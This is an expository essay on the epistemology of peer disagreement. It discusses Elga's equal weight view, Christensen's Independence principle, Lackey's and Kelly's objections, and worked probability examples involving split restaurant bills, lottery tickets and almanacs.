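Elga argues for equal weight by asking what would happen if a person favoured herself in each of a long series of disputes. Two friends judge races between Horse A and Horse B. Each initially thinks the other is an equally good judge, and they never find out who won. Suppose that whenever they disagree, it is reasonable for the first friend to be 70 per cent confident that she is right.

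If she treats the disagreements as independent, she should be about 85 per cent confident after ten of them that she was right in most, and more than 99.9 per cent confident after a hundred. She would then have excellent grounds for thinking herself the better judge, just from comparing her verdicts with her friend's and marking most of his wrong. Elga calls this absurd, even if she really had judged the races much better, because the comparison gives her no evidence that she did. A similar argument rules out giving herself less weight than her friend.

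Epistemologists call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping. Elga compares it to someone who tests his colour vision by looking at a red wall, seeing that it is red, and counting this as a success.

David Enoch, whose reply Justin discusses, accepts some bootstrapping. He argues that people have to start from their own beliefs in thinking about anything, so a person who believes a claim may count someone who disagrees as having made a mistake. He thinks she should become less confident of the claim and trust both herself and the peer less, but reduce her trust in the peer more. He also thinks that refusing to trust oneself beyond one's track record would quickly lead to scepticism.

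Justin objects that Enoch counts the disagreement twice, once against the claim and once against the peer. This objection seems weak, because one observation can bear on several questions. The disagreement between the two watches, for example, makes it more likely both that his is slow and that hers is fast. Justin takes a better reply from Gurpreet Rattan. A person can trust her own faculties in general, knowing that they sometimes fail, and still take special notice when she has evidence that either she or her peer has actually failed. Giving a peer equal weight on such occasions doesn't commit her to doubting everything she thinks the rest of the time.

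The track-record argument rules out giving your own opinion extra weight by default, but it doesn't rule out favouring yourself because of something particular to the occasion. Elga's example is a friend who can't think straight in hot weather. If you were 80 per cent confident beforehand that she would be the mistaken one in any dispute on a hot day, you should be 80 per cent confident of it when such a dispute arises. Elga's general rule is that your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given it before thinking the question through, conditional on what you have since learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. A peer gets half the weight because you expected her to be as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagreed, and a better or worse adviser gets more or less.

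### A worked example

Two people independently answer a question that has many possible answers. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, and they never make the same mistake. Before comparing answers, each should be 90 per cent confident. There are then four possibilities:

| What happened | Probability | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | No |
| Only the first is right | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | Yes |
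| Only the second is right | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | Yes |
| Both are wrong | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | Yes |

If they find that they disagree, they can cross out the top row. The other three rows add up to 0.19, so each person's confidence that she is right should fall from 90 per cent to 0.09/0.19, or about 47 per cent. The probability that both are wrong is 0.01/0.19, or about 5 per cent. On an account that puts the threshold for belief at 80 per cent, neither can go on believing her answer.

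For the restaurant bill, these figures give $43 and $45 a credence of about 0.47 each. All other amounts share the remaining 0.05, so the diners shouldn't settle on $44. Taking the midpoint makes more sense for the two thermometers, because a thermometer's errors tend to scatter around the true temperature, and 22 degrees may well be a better estimate than 20 or 24. Arithmetic mistakes don't usually produce answers close to the right one, and even when they do, averaging a right answer with a wrong one gives a wrong answer.

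The probabilities change quickly when more people join in. Suppose that two friends both get $45, that there are ten possible answers, all equally likely at the start, and that a person who makes a mistake is equally likely to give any of the nine wrong answers. If the three diners work independently, the probability of $45 is nearly 99 per cent and that of $43 is about 1 per cent. Christensen says that a few more peers who got $45 would require the diner to disbelieve $43, and on these assumptions one more peer is enough.

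Some philosophers find equal weight hard to accept in less clear-cut cases. If a person has 99 peers, it seems wrong that her own careful thought should count for only a hundredth of the total. Elga replies that it should count for exactly that much if they have all judged the question independently. He argues that nobody would doubt this if 99 equally good calculators agreed on a different sum. He notes that the view has to allow for how independently peers reached their conclusions, since 99 people who copied one answer would add little more than one person would.

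### Politics, religion and philosophy

On most disputed questions in politics, religion and philosophy, a thoughtful person knows others who seem just as thoughtful but disagree with her. If she has to give each of their opinions the same weight as her own, she will apparently have to suspend judgement about nearly everything she cares about. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness. He and King both try to show that the equal weight view doesn't have this result, while Carter accepts a version of the result and argues that it is less bad than it sounds.

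Elga answers that people seldom count their opponents as peers on questions like abortion. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of this. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be as likely as she is to get it right. By contrast, someone can judge a friend's skill at multiplication without relying on the answer in dispute.

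One objection is that Ann is using one set of disputed opinions to protect another. She could instead treat all these questions as a single disagreement and ask how reliable Beth is on them as a whole. Elga replies that once Ann sets aside so much of her moral and political outlook, there is no fact about what she would think of Beth's reliability, so no verdict follows from the equal weight view. This means Ann is not required to suspend judgement, but it also leaves her with no independent reason to think herself the better judge, and she may end up giving most weight to people who already agree with her. Elga accepts that people should defer most to advisers who share their views on related matters. He also says that where disagreements are shallower, the equal weight view requires much more deference than most people show.

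King doubts that many people meet the strict definitions of a peer. King adds that two people may only seem to disagree because they use a word differently, and that even real peers may lack good reason to regard each other as peers. How well someone responds to evidence may depend on logical skill, carefulness, or background beliefs about which sources to trust. Track records would be the most direct way to compare people on these points, but they are often hard to find for complicated questions. King concludes that the usual argument from peer disagreement to widespread suspension of judgement fails because it seldom applies.

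He doesn't think that this makes controversial beliefs safe, however. People often can't tell whether they are better placed than those who disagree with them, and he accepts that this uncertainty also calls their beliefs into question. The rarity of exact peers provides little protection. Suppose two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, so that one of them must be right. If one of them needs a credence of 0.8 to keep her belief, she must think herself four times as likely as the dissenter to be right. If she thinks the odds are only 60 to 40 in her favour, she should stop believing, even though the other person is not her peer. Christensen makes a similar point about two pollsters. The one with the slightly larger sample has some reason to prefer his own result, but he should still move substantially towards the other's.

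In *On Behalf of Controversial View Agnosticism*, Carter largely avoids the question of who is a peer by starting from disagreements among experts. He argues that belief is inappropriate when experts are split roughly evenly over something central to their subject. If historians disagreed about whether Shackleton's stranded crew ate more seals or more penguins, that would be no reason to doubt the history of Antarctic exploration in general. But experts on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder are sharply divided over a central question about how to manage it, namely the best combination of medication, counselling and lifestyle changes.

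Carter also argues that a person who gives up a belief can still suspect that it is true. He places belief between suspecting and being certain. All three attitudes aim at truth, but a person who suspects something accepts a greater risk of error in return for more chances of being right. For example, a student who leans slightly towards answer B on a multiple-choice test suspects that B is correct but doesn't believe it, and she won't be surprised if it's wrong. By contrast, someone who has no idea whether the number of spiders in a room is odd or even shouldn't suspect either.

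Carter's main example is Mette, a doctoral student who has read widely on whether abstract objects such as numbers exist. She finds the case for Platonism, the view that they do, slightly better than the case against it. Philosophers are about evenly divided on the question. Carter thinks that Mette shouldn't believe Platonism but may suspect that it is true. He adds that suspicions can guide action and form part of a person's social identity. If Mette had to act on one view or the other, acting on her suspicion would be more rational than tossing a coin.

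This is a good account of how many people hold philosophical opinions, but it fits poorly with the equal weight view. If a hundred experts are split evenly and Mette counts herself as one more, 51 out of 101 favour Platonism. That is only half a percentage point above an even split, which is hardly enough to support a suspicion. Her suspicion is reasonable only if she gives her own reading more weight than each expert's. A strict defender of equal weight can't allow that, though Carter can, because he leaves open how much weight peers deserve.

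Christensen is more willing to accept the loss of confidence. He points out that large parts of mathematics, science and everyday knowledge attract almost no disagreement, so the equal weight view doesn't lead to general scepticism. Disagreement is common where evidence is scarce or people respond to it badly, and he thinks philosophers should be less confident because they often make mistakes. He concedes that inquiry may go better when researchers have faith in their pet theories, but he still considers that faith irrational. King's argument helps someone with good grounds for thinking she is much better placed than her opponents. For everyone else, Christensen's conclusion seems hard to avoid if the earlier arguments are sound.

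### Disagreement about the view itself

Jackson worries that conciliatory views undermine themselves, because many able philosophers reject them. Weatherson had already raised this objection to the equal weight view in a note around New Year 2007.

The conciliatory view could be true even if we can't be confident of it at present, because the opinions of philosophers might be misleading evidence about it. But Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, uses a conciliationist called Connie to show a deeper difficulty. She is 0.99 confident of the conciliatory view when she meets Steadman, whom she regards as her philosophical equal and who is just as confident of a steadfast view. She conciliates, and her confidence drops to about 0.5.

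Connie now thinks there is an even chance that she should have ignored Steadman and kept her credence in the conciliatory view at 0.99. If she gives the two views equal weight, she should move up to about 0.75. But at 0.75 she is again fairly sure that conciliating was right, so she should come back down to about 0.62, and so on. Matt Weiner calculated that these adjustments settle at 2/3. If Connie started out certain of the conciliatory view and *c* is her final credence in it, then *c* = 0.5*c* + 1 × (1 − *c*), which gives *c* = 2/3. Christensen still finds the reasoning very odd, because the more likely Connie thinks the conciliatory view is, the more it requires her to lower her confidence in it.

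A related argument is that the conciliatory view is inconsistent. Suppose that, under this view, someone should lower her credence in a theory of knowledge from 0.9 to 0.52 because experts disagree about it. She then learns that philosophers also disagree about the conciliatory view. Applying the view again, she becomes less confident that she should respond to disagreement at all, which seems to be a reason to raise her credence in the theory above 0.52. But a credence above 0.52 is inconsistent with the view she followed to reach it.

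Elga accepts this argument in *How to Disagree About How to Disagree* (2010) and responds that people should conciliate about everything except the right way to respond to disagreement. He argues that this exception isn't special pleading, because every basic method for forming beliefs needs a similar one. A method that recommends a rival over itself gives two incompatible instructions for the same situation. He compares such a method to a consumer magazine that reviews consumer magazines. If the magazine recommends following a rival's ratings instead of its own, and the two rate toasters differently, readers can't follow all of its advice.

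Christensen objects that the same argument would threaten much weaker principles. One is that a person who has thought casually about a claim for ten minutes shouldn't stay confident of it after learning that many smarter and better-informed people have studied it at length and unanimously rejected it. Experts could in theory reject this principle too. If the principle didn't apply to itself, someone who had thought about it for ten minutes could stay sure of it even though all the experts rejected it, which is the arrogance it was meant to prevent. Christensen prefers to make no exception, because he thinks a person with evidence of her own mistakes may be unable to satisfy every ideal of rationality at once. A correct principle can then sometimes require something that conflicts with another ideal, or even with the principle itself. This avoids Elga's exception, but it means giving up the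 natural assumption that a fully rational response is always available.

Jonathan Dixon renewed the attack in *No Hope for Conciliationism* (2024), which Justin quotes and answers. Dixon first argues that, according to conciliationism, peers who recognise that they disagree about a claim should suspend belief in it. Peers recognise that they disagree about conciliationism, so they should suspend belief in conciliationism. His second argument is meant to stop defenders from avoiding this conclusion by revising the view. Peers will almost certainly dispute some of the premises of any defence, and a conciliationist will then have to suspend belief in those premises too.

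Justin replies that a conciliatory view stated in terms of credences doesn't always require peers to suspend belief. If most philosophers were fairly confident of such a view and only a few strongly rejected it, a person could take all their opinions into account and still believe it. For example, if eight peers have a credence of 0.9 and two have 0.1, the average is 0.74, which is enough for belief if the threshold is 0.7. So disagreement about a defence doesn't automatically defeat it.

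This answers Dixon's claim that no version of the view can survive, but it makes the view's survival depend on how many peers accept it. If five of the ten peers had a confidence of 0.9 in the view and five had 0.1, the average would be 0.5. Justin himself says that the view has had a largely negative reception, so peers' actual opinions may be less favourable than those in his example. He claims only that the view remains viable as a working hypothesis.

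Someone who is unsure about the equal weight view may still have to give up a belief when a peer disagrees. The person in the earlier example was 90 per cent confident of an answer before an equally reliable judge disagreed. Suppose she has a credence of 2/3 in the equal weight view, on which she should drop to 0.47, and 1/3 in a steadfast view, on which she may stay at 0.9. Averaging the two figures, weighted by her credence in each view, gives about 0.62. If belief requires a credence of at least 0.8, she should still give up the belief.

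## What may count as a reason to discount a peer

Elga allows that even if you give peers equal weight, you may discount a friend who can't think straight in hot weather. But you may not discount him for getting the answer wrong if your only reason for thinking it wrong is the calculation he disputes. The principle behind this distinction, which Christensen calls Independence, is that when you decide whether to change your opinion of a claim, you must assess how much another person's opinion of it is worth without relying on the reasoning that led to your own.

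Independence rules out this argument: "I concluded that each share is $43. My friend denies it, so she is wrong and I can ignore her." That argument would let a novice dismiss any number of experts. Independence also rules out less direct versions. Suppose a diner calculates that each share is $42.87 before rounding up. He can't argue that his friend's answer of $45 is wrong because $42.87 doesn't round up to $45, since the $42.87 comes from a calculation she may be disputing. So Independence requires him to set aside his reasoning as well as his conclusion.

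### Grounds that Independence allows

Tiredness, drink, distraction and lack of time are acceptable reasons to discount someone, and so is a known bias. Christensen thinks a friend may discount the opinion of a mother who is sure her son is the best violinist in his school, because parents tend to overrate their children. The friend can know this without judging the boy's playing. The diner may likewise discount a child who is just learning arithmetic.

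He may also discount his friend's answer if she hasn't checked it. Suppose she says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen argues that he can discount her answer because he has compared the figure with the total, which is a much safer method than mental arithmetic, and she almost certainly hasn't. This may seem to break the rule, because he also disbelieves $450 on the grounds that it is more than the whole bill. But he is relying on a fact about how each of them reasoned, and he would have rejected $450 for the same reason if he had got it himself.

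Feeling certain is not enough to discount a peer. Christensen imagines two people who can "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime and are very rarely wrong. If one thinks a number is prime and the other thinks it isn't, neither can settle the matter by saying how obvious the answer looks.

A critic might prefer to keep the original reasoning and weigh it against the dissent. Christensen replies with an example in which two diners add 20 per cent to a $71.20 bill and split it equally. Each owes $42.72, which rounds up to $43, and those figures allow no other answer. If one diner gives this reasoning full weight, nothing can outweigh it, including his knowledge that he sometimes makes mistakes. So anyone who thinks he should lose even a little confidence must allow him to set the reasoning partly aside. The argument is convincing for arithmetic. Christensen extends it to all reasoning,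 but where the evidence is inconclusive, a critic can more easily treat dissent as one more piece of evidence.

### When a colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4

Some disagreement is so strange that it seems to discredit the person who disagrees. Oppy's survey *Disagreement* includes a case from the literature in which two people who have been colleagues for ten years are working out who will attend a conference. One says that two people are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday, so four are going, since 2 + 2 = 4. The other replies that 2 + 2 does not equal 4. The first feels well, has never had reason to doubt her colleague and knows that he is sincere. Nearly everyone thinks she should keep her belief and conclude that something has gone wrong with him.

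Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, explains such cases by arguing that the force of a disagreement depends on how confident a person was justified in being beforehand and on what she knows about her own situation. The colleague in the café has overwhelming justification for believing that 2 + 2 = 4. She also knows that she isn't drunk, drugged or joking, and she can't be as sure of this about him, so she can stop treating him as a peer. The diner in the restaurant knows the same things about himself, but one quick sum in his head doesn't justify enough confidence for them to matter. Since the justification for the original belief helps to decide whether the dissenter still counts as a peer, Lackey rejects Independence.

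Christensen's lottery case is a problem for this view. A man's friend holds one of a million lottery tickets. Each ticket has three six-digit numbers printed on it, and their sum is the number entered in the draw. He is 99.9999 per cent confident that her ticket lost, and when he adds the numbers in his head, the total doesn't match the winning number. She then adds them herself and says that she has won. If he can rule out a joke, he should become far less confident that she lost.

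We can use assumed figures to see how such strong justification can be undermined. Suppose each of them makes a mistake in one sum in a hundred, and a mistaken total has one chance in a million of matching the winning number. The probability that she won and he added wrongly is 1/1,000,000 × 1/100, or one in 100 million. The probability that she lost and her mistake produced the winning number is 1/100 × 1/1,000,000, which is the same. So he should think it about as likely as not that she won. This result depends on Christensen's condition about joking, because if friends falsely claimed a win for even one ticket in 10,000, a joke would be 10,000 times as likely as either of these explanations.

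The man's belief was extremely well justified, and he knows that he is sober and sincere, so Lackey's view seems to let him keep it. In *Disagreeing with Confidence*, Besong objects more generally that, on the most straightforward reading of Lackey's view, this kind of personal information always favours the person who has it if their justified confidence is high, which would permit dogmatism. Oppy describes two judges who have agreed on the winners of 20,000 horse races and been right every time, but now disagree. Each has excellent grounds for confidence and feels fine, but surely neither can simply ignore the other.

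A defender of Lackey could reply that knowing you are sober helps only against errors that sobriety would prevent. People seldom notice when they add numbers wrongly, so the man's personal information doesn't favour him. This seems right, but then the kind of error that might explain the dispute is what matters, which is close to Christensen's own view.

### Christensen's explanation of extreme dissent

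Christensen agrees that a person can keep their belief in the strangest cases, but he thinks they can do so without breaking Independence. In his example, a diner works out the shares on paper, checks them, and then repeats the sum several ways on a reliable calculator, getting $43 every time. His friend, who seems to have been just as careful, announces $45.

Two careful people almost never end up in this position. When they do, one of them may be joking, lying or conducting an experiment, or may be drunk or ill and not really thinking. The diner can rule out most of these explanations for himself but not for his friend, so he should think she is probably the one who is wrong.

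Some made-up figures show why this works here but not after a quick mental sum. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the friend is joking or ill, and the diner can rule this out for himself. If each of them has a 1 in 100 chance of an ordinary slip, slips explain nearly all their disagreements, and the chance that the diner is wrong is just under 50 per cent. If careful checking cuts each person's chance of a slip to one in a million, by far the most likely explanation is that the friend is joking or ill, and the chance that the diner is wrong falls to about 1 per cent.

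The diner could have gone through this reasoning before the bill arrived, since it doesn't depend on which answer he gets. Christensen takes this as a sign that the reasoning doesn't beg the question. The same reasoning applies to the colleague in the café. In Oppy's version he is sincere, which rules out a joke, but he may still be ill or drugged. She has better grounds for ruling this out in her own case than in his. Christensen's approach gives a less definite answer for the 20,000 races. Such good records make an honest mistake very unlikely, but a judge who misses a close finish may have no sign that anything went wrong.

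Christensen doesn't think this reasoning protects beliefs about politics or philosophy. Hardly anyone disputes simple sums that people have checked carefully, but sincere error is common on controversial questions, so a joke or a breakdown is a poor explanation of dissent there.

### Repeated and wholesale disagreement

Repeated disagreement can be a reason to discount someone's opinion even when a single dispute would not be. Christensen adapts a case of Kelly's in which a meteorology student disagrees with a stranger over one claim, and then over two dozen more that are largely unrelated. After the first dispute, the student should become much less confident. After all of them, he should suspect that one of them is very bad at meteorology. If he has better grounds for ruling this out for himself than for the stranger, he can regain most of his confidence.

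Christensen illustrates this with almanacs. Suppose 99 per cent of almanacs are right 98 per cent of the time, while the other 1 per cent are right only 1 per cent of the time. You are sure yours is a good one, but you know nothing about a stranger's. If the claims are either true or false and the almanacs make their mistakes independently, your confidence in a claim should fall from 98 to about 60 per cent when the stranger's almanac contradicts yours. If it also contradicts yours on a second claim, your confidence in the first should rise to about 93 per cent, because the stranger's almanac is now probably one of the bad ones. This reasoning depends on having good reason to trust your own almanac.

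Christensen considers a harder case, in which a man in a foil hat says that nearly everyone is deluded and that Elvis told him so from a waffle. He disputes so many of your beliefs that you may have no neutral grounds left for thinking you are the saner one. If keeping a belief required such grounds, you would have to give up almost all your beliefs. Christensen therefore suggests that someone's disagreement should change your confidence only to the extent that you have good independent reasons to think they are about as well informed as you and as likely to have reasoned correctly. Your friend's record gives you such reasons in the restaurant case, but you have few for the man in the foil hat.

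This also gives Christensen a different account of Elga's Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and most related questions. Even if Ann sets all of those questions aside, she may know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. Beth's opinion should then carry some weight, though less the more questions they disagree on.

### Denying well-known history

In *Disagreement and the Burdens of Judgment* (2013), Kelly objects to Independence with the case of someone who has overwhelming evidence that the Holocaust happened and meets a person who denies it. The natural response is to conclude from this evidence that the denier is badly wrong, but Independence seems to forbid that.

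In Justin's version of the case, a copy-editor mentions an article she has read about the fourteenth-century plague, and Max, an editor she respects, says he doesn't believe the plague ever happened. She considers him her peer on common historical knowledge, and he doesn't seem drunk or tired. On Christensen's approach, she could conclude that Max is probably joking, ill or paying off a silly bet.

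Justin reports that Kelly finds this kind of explanation too artificial, because someone who discovers that two of her beliefs conflict wouldn't assess one while ignoring her overwhelming evidence for the other. Justin replies that a peer's dissent is more like reaching two answers to the same question at different times, from similar evidence. It would be unreasonable to reject the second answer just because it conflicts with the first.

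Lord, in *From Independence to Conciliationism* (2014), raises a different objection, which Justin also discusses. Even if the copy-editor can dismiss Max in the way Christensen describes, she should also be able to dismiss him because she has overwhelming evidence of the plague. A principle that rules out this legitimate reason is false, even if it allows others.

The Holocaust case is harder for Christensen to answer, because some deniers are sincere and sober. A defender could point out that hostility to Jews often motivates Holocaust denial, which is a reason to distrust deniers, as we distrust proud parents. But much of what people know about deniers comes from historians whose work the deniers reject, so it isn't clear how independent of the dispute this reason is. A simpler reply may be that the equal weight view also counts the opinions of the many people who accept that the Holocaust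 happened and are at least as well placed to judge as the denier.

### Setting aside only what the dissent calls into question

Justin's solution is to narrow Independence, so that a person has to set aside only the reasoning that the dissent calls into question. Christensen had already suggested something similar. Suppose two diners agree that each share is $42.87 before rounding up to the next dollar, but one insists that the final answer is $45. The other may now use the $42.87, because both accept it.

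Justin decides which reasons to set aside by asking what the two people are peers about. The copy-editor and Max are peers on common historical knowledge, so she can't dismiss him on the grounds that everyone learns about the plague at school. But she can use the article, which goes beyond common knowledge and which Max may not have read. If both were experts on the plague, she would have to set aside much more.

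This gives the right result, but the article doesn't seem to be what entitles her to dismiss Max, since she would have been just as entitled to do so the day before she read it. Justin acknowledges the related problem that she could no longer use the article against Max if he had read it too. He also leaves open whether a vivid memory of a school lesson counts as common knowledge. His principle alone isn't enough to settle the 2 + 2 = 4 case either, since the two colleagues are peers on simple arithmetic and neither has special evidence about it. The colleague in the café still needs Christensen's explanation, which Justin's principle allows her to use.

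The narrower principle works better for a case of Moon's that Justin discusses. A reliable source tells a woman that David is at a party and that Peter is unreliable about where David is. At the party, Peter tells her that David stayed at home. She can surely dismiss what Peter says, but the original principle seems not to allow it, because her reason for distrusting him comes from the same report as her belief about David. The narrower principle lets her use the part of the report about Peter, since Peter disputes only where David is. Arguably, after the warning, she had no reason to regard Peter as a peer on this question.

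The versions compare as follows:

| Case | Christensen | Lackey | Justin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend gets $45, not $43 | Lose confidence | Lose confidence | Lose confidence |
| A colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4 | Keep the belief | Keep the belief | Keep it, using Christensen's explanation |
| Max denies the Black Death | Keep it if he is probably joking or ill | Keep the belief | Keep it if there is evidence beyond common knowledge |
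| A friend says her lottery ticket won | Lose confidence | Keep the belief, on the simplest reading | Lose confidence |

Lackey's view fits the case of Max most naturally but may give the wrong answer in the lottery case. Christensen's view gives the most convincing answers overall, though it doesn't easily account for sincere people who deny well-documented events.

### Checking again after a dispute

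The diner can still do a second calculation after setting his first aside. Brauer (2023), in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, points out that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean either one particular piece of reasoning or all reasoning of that type. He argues that Independence is false if it excludes the whole type and extremely weak if it excludes only the one piece. If it excluded all arithmetic of the same type, the diner could not rely on a second sum, however carefully he did it. But if it excluded only the first sum, he might repeat the same steps and claim to have new evidence.

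A better test is whether the second attempt could easily have come out differently if the first was wrong. Suppose the diner gives $43 and $45 even odds after the dispute, there are ten possible answers, and any new calculation is right 99 per cent of the time if the first answer was right. He then gets $43 again. How much this should move him depends on how he got it:

- If he only recited his first argument, he would have reached $43 whether or not it was correct, so he should stay at 50 per cent.
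- If he redid the sum in his head, and a mistake in the first attempt had a 50 per cent chance of recurring, he should rise to about 66 per cent.
- If he used a separate method that is also right 99 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, he should rise to about 99.9 per cent.

A calculator therefore gives him better evidence than redoing the sum in his head, although he could still type in the wrong total. His friend should check too, and both should report results that count against their own answers. If he keeps recalculating until he gets $43 and then stops, that result is much weaker evidence.

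The diners can also compare their track records, provided that something other than their own opinions settled the earlier disputes. Otherwise they would be bootstrapping, as in Elga's horse races. The most useful record covers sums they disagreed on and then checked with a calculator. Philosophers seldom have such an independent check, and a philosopher who rereads her own argument and finds it convincing again has learned little about whether it is sound.

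## The case for keeping the belief

Steadfast views build on the possibility that a person's argument is sound, even if she may have learned little by rereading it and finding it convincing. If two peers have the same evidence and only one has judged it correctly, it seems strange to require her to move towards the one who misjudged it.

The equal weight view relies on a symmetry between peers, who are equally able and equally well informed. Kelly (2005) replies in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that one peer may still have weighed the evidence better this time. He compares peers to equally skilled chess players, one of whom may win a game decisively without being the better player. So a person can think she did better than a peer on this occasion without thinking she is cleverer or less likely to make the next mistake. Anyone who accepts Independence will object that she is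 relying on the reasoning in dispute. Kelly answers that the reasonable party is usually whoever drew the conclusion that the evidence actually supports, even if it is hard to tell who that is.

### Two opinions that cancel out

Suppose two people have the same evidence, which supports a claim, but one believes the claim and the other denies it. After they meet, their evidence also includes the facts that one peer believes the claim and one denies it. Kelly argues that if the two opinions have equal weight, the original evidence still determines which answer is more probable. On the right-reasons view, the opinions cancel out completely, so the person who judged the evidence correctly can stay exactly as confident as she was. The other should change her mind, but only because she should never have held her belief.

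However, the believer already had an opinion before she met her peer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this reply to Jonathan Matheson, who defended conciliation against Kelly in *Conciliatory Views of Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2009). An example with invented figures shows how much that earlier opinion matters. Suppose the original evidence makes the claim four times as likely to be true as false, which is a credence of 0.8, and a peer's opinion multiplies those odds by four if the peer believes the claim and divides them by four if the peer denies it.

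- If the believer's own opinion counts as evidence, her odds before the meeting should have been 16 to 1, a credence of about 0.94. The dissent brings her down to 0.8.
- If her own opinion doesn't count, she starts at 0.8. She has nothing to set against the dissent, so she falls to 0.5.

Her confidence stays the same only if her opinion starts to count as evidence at the moment when someone disagrees with it.

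Kelly also suggests that a peer's opinion may add nothing for someone who already has the peer's evidence. An insurer charges teenagers more because young drivers tend to be reckless. If the insurer could observe how recklessly a particular teenager drives, her age would no longer matter, and charging extra for it would count the same risk twice. Kelly doesn't regard this argument as decisive, and the comparison has a weakness. The insurer knows how the teenager drives, but someone with complicated evidence may misread it. A juror who has seen the laboratory results still learns something from a forensic expert who thinks they point to guilt.

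Matheson also replies, in his later chapter *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, that if one reliable judge thinks the evidence supports a claim and another thinks it supports the opposite, both should suspend judgement about what it supports. He imagines a graduate student who sends a proof to several professors. Half reply that it is sound and half that it isn't, and none explains why. The proof is sound, but until she learns more, she can hardly be confident of the theorem on the basis of the proof. If she were, she would have to say something like "the theorem is true, but I have no idea whether my proof supports it".

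Another argument in Kelly's early paper doesn't depend on cancellation. He asks why actual dissent should matter more than dissent that might easily have occurred. His example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two, on which philosophers have long disagreed. If a tyrant killed everyone who favoured one box, the survivors' agreement would be no evidence for their answer. Kelly then imagines a world with the same arguments as ours in which, by chance, everyone who has studied the problem favours one box. A student there has no better arguments for one box than a student here, so Kelly doubts that she should reach a different view.

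The tyrant example is convincing because killing people doesn't test their reasoning. But in the unanimous world, if many able people worked through the arguments separately and all favoured one box, each of them tested those arguments, and the student should take the results into account. Kelly later accepted much of this.

### The total evidence view

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, Kelly gives up the claim that someone who judged the evidence correctly may ignore a peer. He describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and is rightly almost certain of it. A colleague studies the proof carefully and declares it unsound. Others, working separately, say the same, and eventually every other mathematician does. They are all mistaken, but she would be unreasonable to stay almost certain. And if all of them together should lower her confidence, the first should lower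 it a little. Otherwise she could be just as confident when she met the second colleague as before she met the first, and the same would then be true of the third.

Kelly also argues that two opposed opinions of equal strength can affect the rational credence even if they favour neither side, because they increase the share of the evidence that supports agnosticism. On this "total evidence view", if the original evidence strongly supports a claim, the rational credence after a disagreement is lower than before but still above 0.5. Kelly gives no formula for the size of the drop because he thinks the balance between the original evidence and the opinions varies from case to case.

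When the original evidence is overwhelming, a peer's opinion may count for almost nothing. Kelly uses this to explain why a diner may dismiss his friend's answer of $450. The size of the bill is enough to rule that answer out, so Kelly sees no need for a theory about what the friend forgot to check.

With enough peers, their opinions outweigh the original evidence and the view gives nearly the same advice as equal weight, but only if the peers reached their opinions independently. Kelly takes an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic ones. Those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. If students held these views because their teachers did, their opinions add no evidence beyond their teachers' opinions, and counting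 each one separately greatly exaggerates the evidence on both sides.

The view can also explain cases that seem to favour equal weight. Two people with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race from the finish line. It looks to one as though Horse A won, and to the other as though Horse B did. Kelly agrees that both should suspend judgement. Each began with different evidence, which was how the finish looked to her, and once they share it, the total favours neither horse. It doesn't follow that people should split the difference when they have had the same evidence all along.

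#### Two peers who both misjudge the evidence

In Christensen's story of Wrong and Wronger, the two start with confidence of 0.7 and 0.9 in a claim and meet at 0.8, although the evidence supports only 0.3. Kelly doubts that they can make 0.8 rational just by comparing notes. On the total evidence view, they should end up lower, because the original evidence still counts against the claim.

He then applies the same reasoning to one person. If the opinions of four peers determine what it is rational to believe, and the opinions of three or two do as well, it seems arbitrary to deny that one opinion is enough. But then someone who reaches a credence of 0.7 by misjudging the evidence becomes rational as soon as she notices that her credence is 0.7.

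Christensen replies that Wrong and Wronger respond properly to each other but still don't reach a rational credence. Kelly anticipated this answer and thinks it raises a problem in the companion case of Right and Wrong. Right starts at 0.2, which the evidence supports, Wrong starts at 0.8, and both move to 0.5. They now have the same original evidence, the same facts about who believed what, and the same credence. Kelly finds it hard to see how 0.5 could be rational for one of them and not for the other.

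Christensen answers that the same fact can give one person a reason for doubt but not another. He imagines being in a trial of a drug that makes people bad at algebra without their noticing. Each time, he has a 50 per cent chance of receiving the drug. This gives him a strong reason to doubt his answer to an algebra problem, but it gives a bystander no reason to doubt hers, even if she knows about the trial.

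Similarly, a person can check her reasoning against someone else's opinion but not against her own. A diner who gets $43 learns nothing new about the bill by reflecting that he got $43, but he does learn something if his friend also gets $43. The peer who started at 0.2 therefore has evidence that supports 0.2 and one outside opinion that points the other way. For the peer who started at 0.8, the evidence and the outside opinion both support 0.2, so he has no reason to stop at 0.5. A bystander who studied the evidence would have two outside opinions, one on each side, and should end up below 0.5. Christensen thinks that Kelly's argument about balanced opinions is right about the bystander but doesn't apply to the peers. His answer also removes the problem about one person, since noticing her own credence gives her no new support for it.

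Matheson goes further and says that 0.8 may be rational. Each peer has learned that a reliable judge thinks the evidence strongly supports the claim. This evidence is misleading, but people should respond to misleading evidence too. Similarly, a mathematician who has checked a proof several times may have good reason to believe its conclusion even if the proof contains a subtle error. Kelly thinks people may rationally believe a flawed argument's conclusion if many reliable peers have independently made the same mistake. But here there are only two peers, and they still have the evidence against the claim in front of them. Christensen's reply seems better because they would still have to re-examine that evidence.

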